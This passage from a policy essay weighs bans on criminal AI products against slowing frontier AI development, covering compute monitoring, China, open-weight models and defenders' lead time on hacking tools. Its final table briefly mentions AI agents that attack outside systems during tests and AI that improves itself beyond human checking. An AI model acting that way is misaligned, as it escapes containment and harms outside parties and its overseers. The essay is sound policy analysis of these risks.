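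Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption may become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. The case for slowing development is therefore stronger if application bans fail to stop criminals than if they work.

### What authorities would have to monitor

Barnett argues that steering AI "largely" needs the same infrastructure as stopping it, although people sometimes present steering as the moderate alternative. A government that wants developers to use certain safety methods, or to be more careful with certain kinds of research, has to know who is training what, which requires knowing where the AI chips are and what they are being used for. Other countries must be able to check this too, or each will suspect its rivals of cheating.

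Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI development. He acknowledges that governments can monitor less if they accept much less certainty, for example by relying on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports.

His argument applies to rules about how companies train models, which include most system bans, but not to the ban on criminal products drafted earlier. A prosecutor can use the advertisement, instructions and payments to prove that someone sold a ransomware assistant, without inspecting a data centre. Application bans have this advantage because their goal is more modest, and they can succeed without finding every offender.

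A government would need more monitoring to ensure that nobody used AI for hacking than to enforce a halt on training. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. The files for a leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Authorities can find the buildings where companies train such models, but they can't search every place where someone might run one.

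The difference shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years at the low estimate, or about three in two years at the high one. Limits on computing power therefore can't last unless governments also restrict research, and Barnett concedes that research restrictions would be hard to enforce.

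Some supporters of a complete stop conclude that it would be easier to enforce than rules on how AI is used. If an agreement permits some kinds of AI, inspectors must tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips, and governments must keep agreeing on which is which. A country that decides to cheat already has everything it needs and might become dangerous within days by retraining a model. If the chips and the factories that make them no longer existed, that country would need years to rebuild them, which would give others time to respond.

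This argument is strong for a treaty between great powers, where a single violation could be disastrous, but weak for ordinary crime, since nobody expects a law against burglary to prevent every burglary. It also leaves out the political difficulty of getting the United States and China to dismantle an industry both are counting on. A stop could be simple to enforce once everyone had accepted it and still be the hardest rule to get accepted. It would also give up the benefits of permitted AI, including the tools that defenders now use to repair software.

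### China, open-weight developers and motives

The most common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. Amodei agrees that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and wants to keep American export controls. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the November essay, the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

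Lifland doubts that the lead is long enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the United States could manage alone, and that this would require an agreement with China. The two countries have at least begun to talk, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies improve their models partly by distillation, which means training them on the answers of stronger American models, and some may steal methods or weights. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. Their argument is probably right to some extent, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

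*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. The paper identifies three dangers in such a race: the other side might win, the race might lead to war, and both sides might lose control of the AI. Even if the paper is wrong about China's intentions, the last danger doesn't depend on who wins.

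Open-weight models are hard to control under either approach. A limit on frontier models doesn't affect an open-weight developer that is six months behind until it reaches the limit, and may not affect it even then if it is abroad. That developer can keep publishing stronger models while the leaders wait. An application ban is also hard to enforce against these models, because nobody can recall published copies, but it can't make the problem worse, as slowing only the leaders can.

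Critics also distrust the motives of the companies asking for a slowdown. Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic tries to stay in front to set a good example, which pushes everyone else to go faster. Leicht mentions Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that the company might move computing power from research to serving customers. He adds that cynics might reply that Meta has always been better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs.

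A waiting period restricts whichever company has the strongest model, so it is an odd way for that company to protect its lead. Rules that require outside assessors and large safety teams are more suspect, because small competitors can least afford them. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and legislators can deal with the motive by having someone else set the numbers. Companies also have interests in the debate about direction. A ban on criminal chatbots would cost a frontier company almost nothing, so the company may be tempted to support it as a substitute for more expensive rules.

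### How slowing the leaders can help attackers

When AI makes it easier to find flaws in software, security depends heavily on how long defenders have the best tools to themselves. This lead time lasts from when a capability appears in a restricted model until it appears in an openly available one. Defenders can use it to find flaws and install fixes.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that a restricted model finds a large set of flaws, and that the number of unpatched systems halves every two months from then on. If the lead time is *L* months, the share of systems still exposed when an open-weight model catches up is

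exposed share = 0.5^(*L* ÷ 2)

With a lead time of six months, the share of systems still exposed halves three times, to 12.5%. The share is 35% with three months and 4.4% with nine. Losing three months of lead time therefore increases exposure more than gaining three months reduces it.

The next table shows several policies applied to a six-month lead time. Month 0 is when defenders would get the new capability if nobody slowed anything down.

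| Policy | Defenders get the capability | Anyone can download it | Lead time | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months | 12.5% |
| Slow only the leaders, by three months | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months | 35% |
| Slow the leaders by three months, and their imitators by two as a result | Month 3 | Month 8 | 5 months | 18% |
| Slow everyone by three months | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months | 12.5% |
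| Let only defenders use the new model, which delays imitators by three months | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 months | 4.4% |

Slowing only the leaders is the worst policy here, because defenders get the capability three months later while criminals get it on the same day as before. Most of this disadvantage disappears if Chinese and other open-weight developers depend heavily on copying American models, as Lifland and colleagues suggest. Slowing everyone leaves defenders' lead over criminals unchanged and gives people three more months to prepare in other ways, such as replacing old equipment.

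Tiered access does best in the example because it restricts who uses a model without delaying its development. It would still help if it didn't slow imitators at all, since defenders would keep their six months of lead time. Release restrictions work the same way only if they exempt defenders. If a government makes a company withdraw a model from everyone, defenders lose that time for as long as the suspension lasts.

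Amodei's waiting period falls between an application ban and a slowdown in development. During it, a company could not use a new model to improve the next one, but could give the new model to a hospital's security staff on the first day. The harm to defenders would come later, when the company's next model was delayed and its foreign rivals' models were not.

The example assumes that every system is eventually patched, but about half of those with the PHP flaws may never be. If half of all systems are never patched and the rest follow the same pattern, about 68% are still exposed after three months, 56% after six and 52% after nine. Lead time then matters much less than getting neglected systems repaired or switched off.

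### How long the lead time is now

The latest figures are closer to the example's bad case than to its good one, at least for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a public proprietary model first matched each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

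The gap in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on their index of hacking skill, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has come out since then, so the gap may already be smaller.

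The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months between frontier and open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In the illustrative example, shortening the gap from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of those ranges, would raise the share of exposed systems from about 6% to 15%. The institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

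These figures may understate some defenders' lead. Raschka counts from the day a proprietary model became public and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A bank that uses a restricted model before its public release gets that extra time, but most hospitals and councils don't.

### Harms and remedies

Application bans and slower development mostly deal with different harms, so one can rarely replace the other. They affect each other mainly through lead time, the time defenders have to prepare for criminals. A slowdown that covers only the leading developers can shorten that time, and no ban on criminal products would make up for the loss. For hacking, the most promising combination is probably a narrow ban on criminal products and early access for defenders, because neither requires anyone to slow down. A ban on criminal products is irrelevant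 to the risk of AI that improves itself faster than people can check it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate four possible futures by their risks. They judge an international halt to have a low risk of misuse and of people losing control of AI, and today's light regulation to have a high risk of both. Their ratings and the entries below are judgments, not measurements. "Slower development" means slowing all the leading companies, with or without an international deal.

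| Harm | Ban on criminal AI products | Slower development | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners who buy hacking tools | Probably deters some, perhaps for only a few weeks | Little effect, because existing models are good enough | About the same as the ban alone |
| Skilled criminals who run open-weight models | Little effect | Helps if open-weight developers slow down too, but can make things worse if they don't | About the same as slowing alone |
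| Sexual deepfakes | A similar ban on nudification apps may reduce casual use, but the evidence is only days old | Almost none, because the tools already exist | About the same as the ban alone |
| Agents that attack outside systems during tests | None | Gives developers time to improve containment but doesn't make them do it | Still needs a duty to contain agents |
| Attackers who learn from published patches | Very little | Delays better tools for attackers and for defenders | Still needs money for maintainers and faster patching |
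| Hacking by governments | None | Helps only if a deal covers those governments and others can check | About the same as slowing alone |
| AI that improves itself faster than people can check | None | A few months' delay from a 60-day wait, and more from stricter limits | About the same as slowing alone |
| Burden on lawful users | Falls mainly on security testers | Falls on everyone who would benefit from better models | Security testers bear both |
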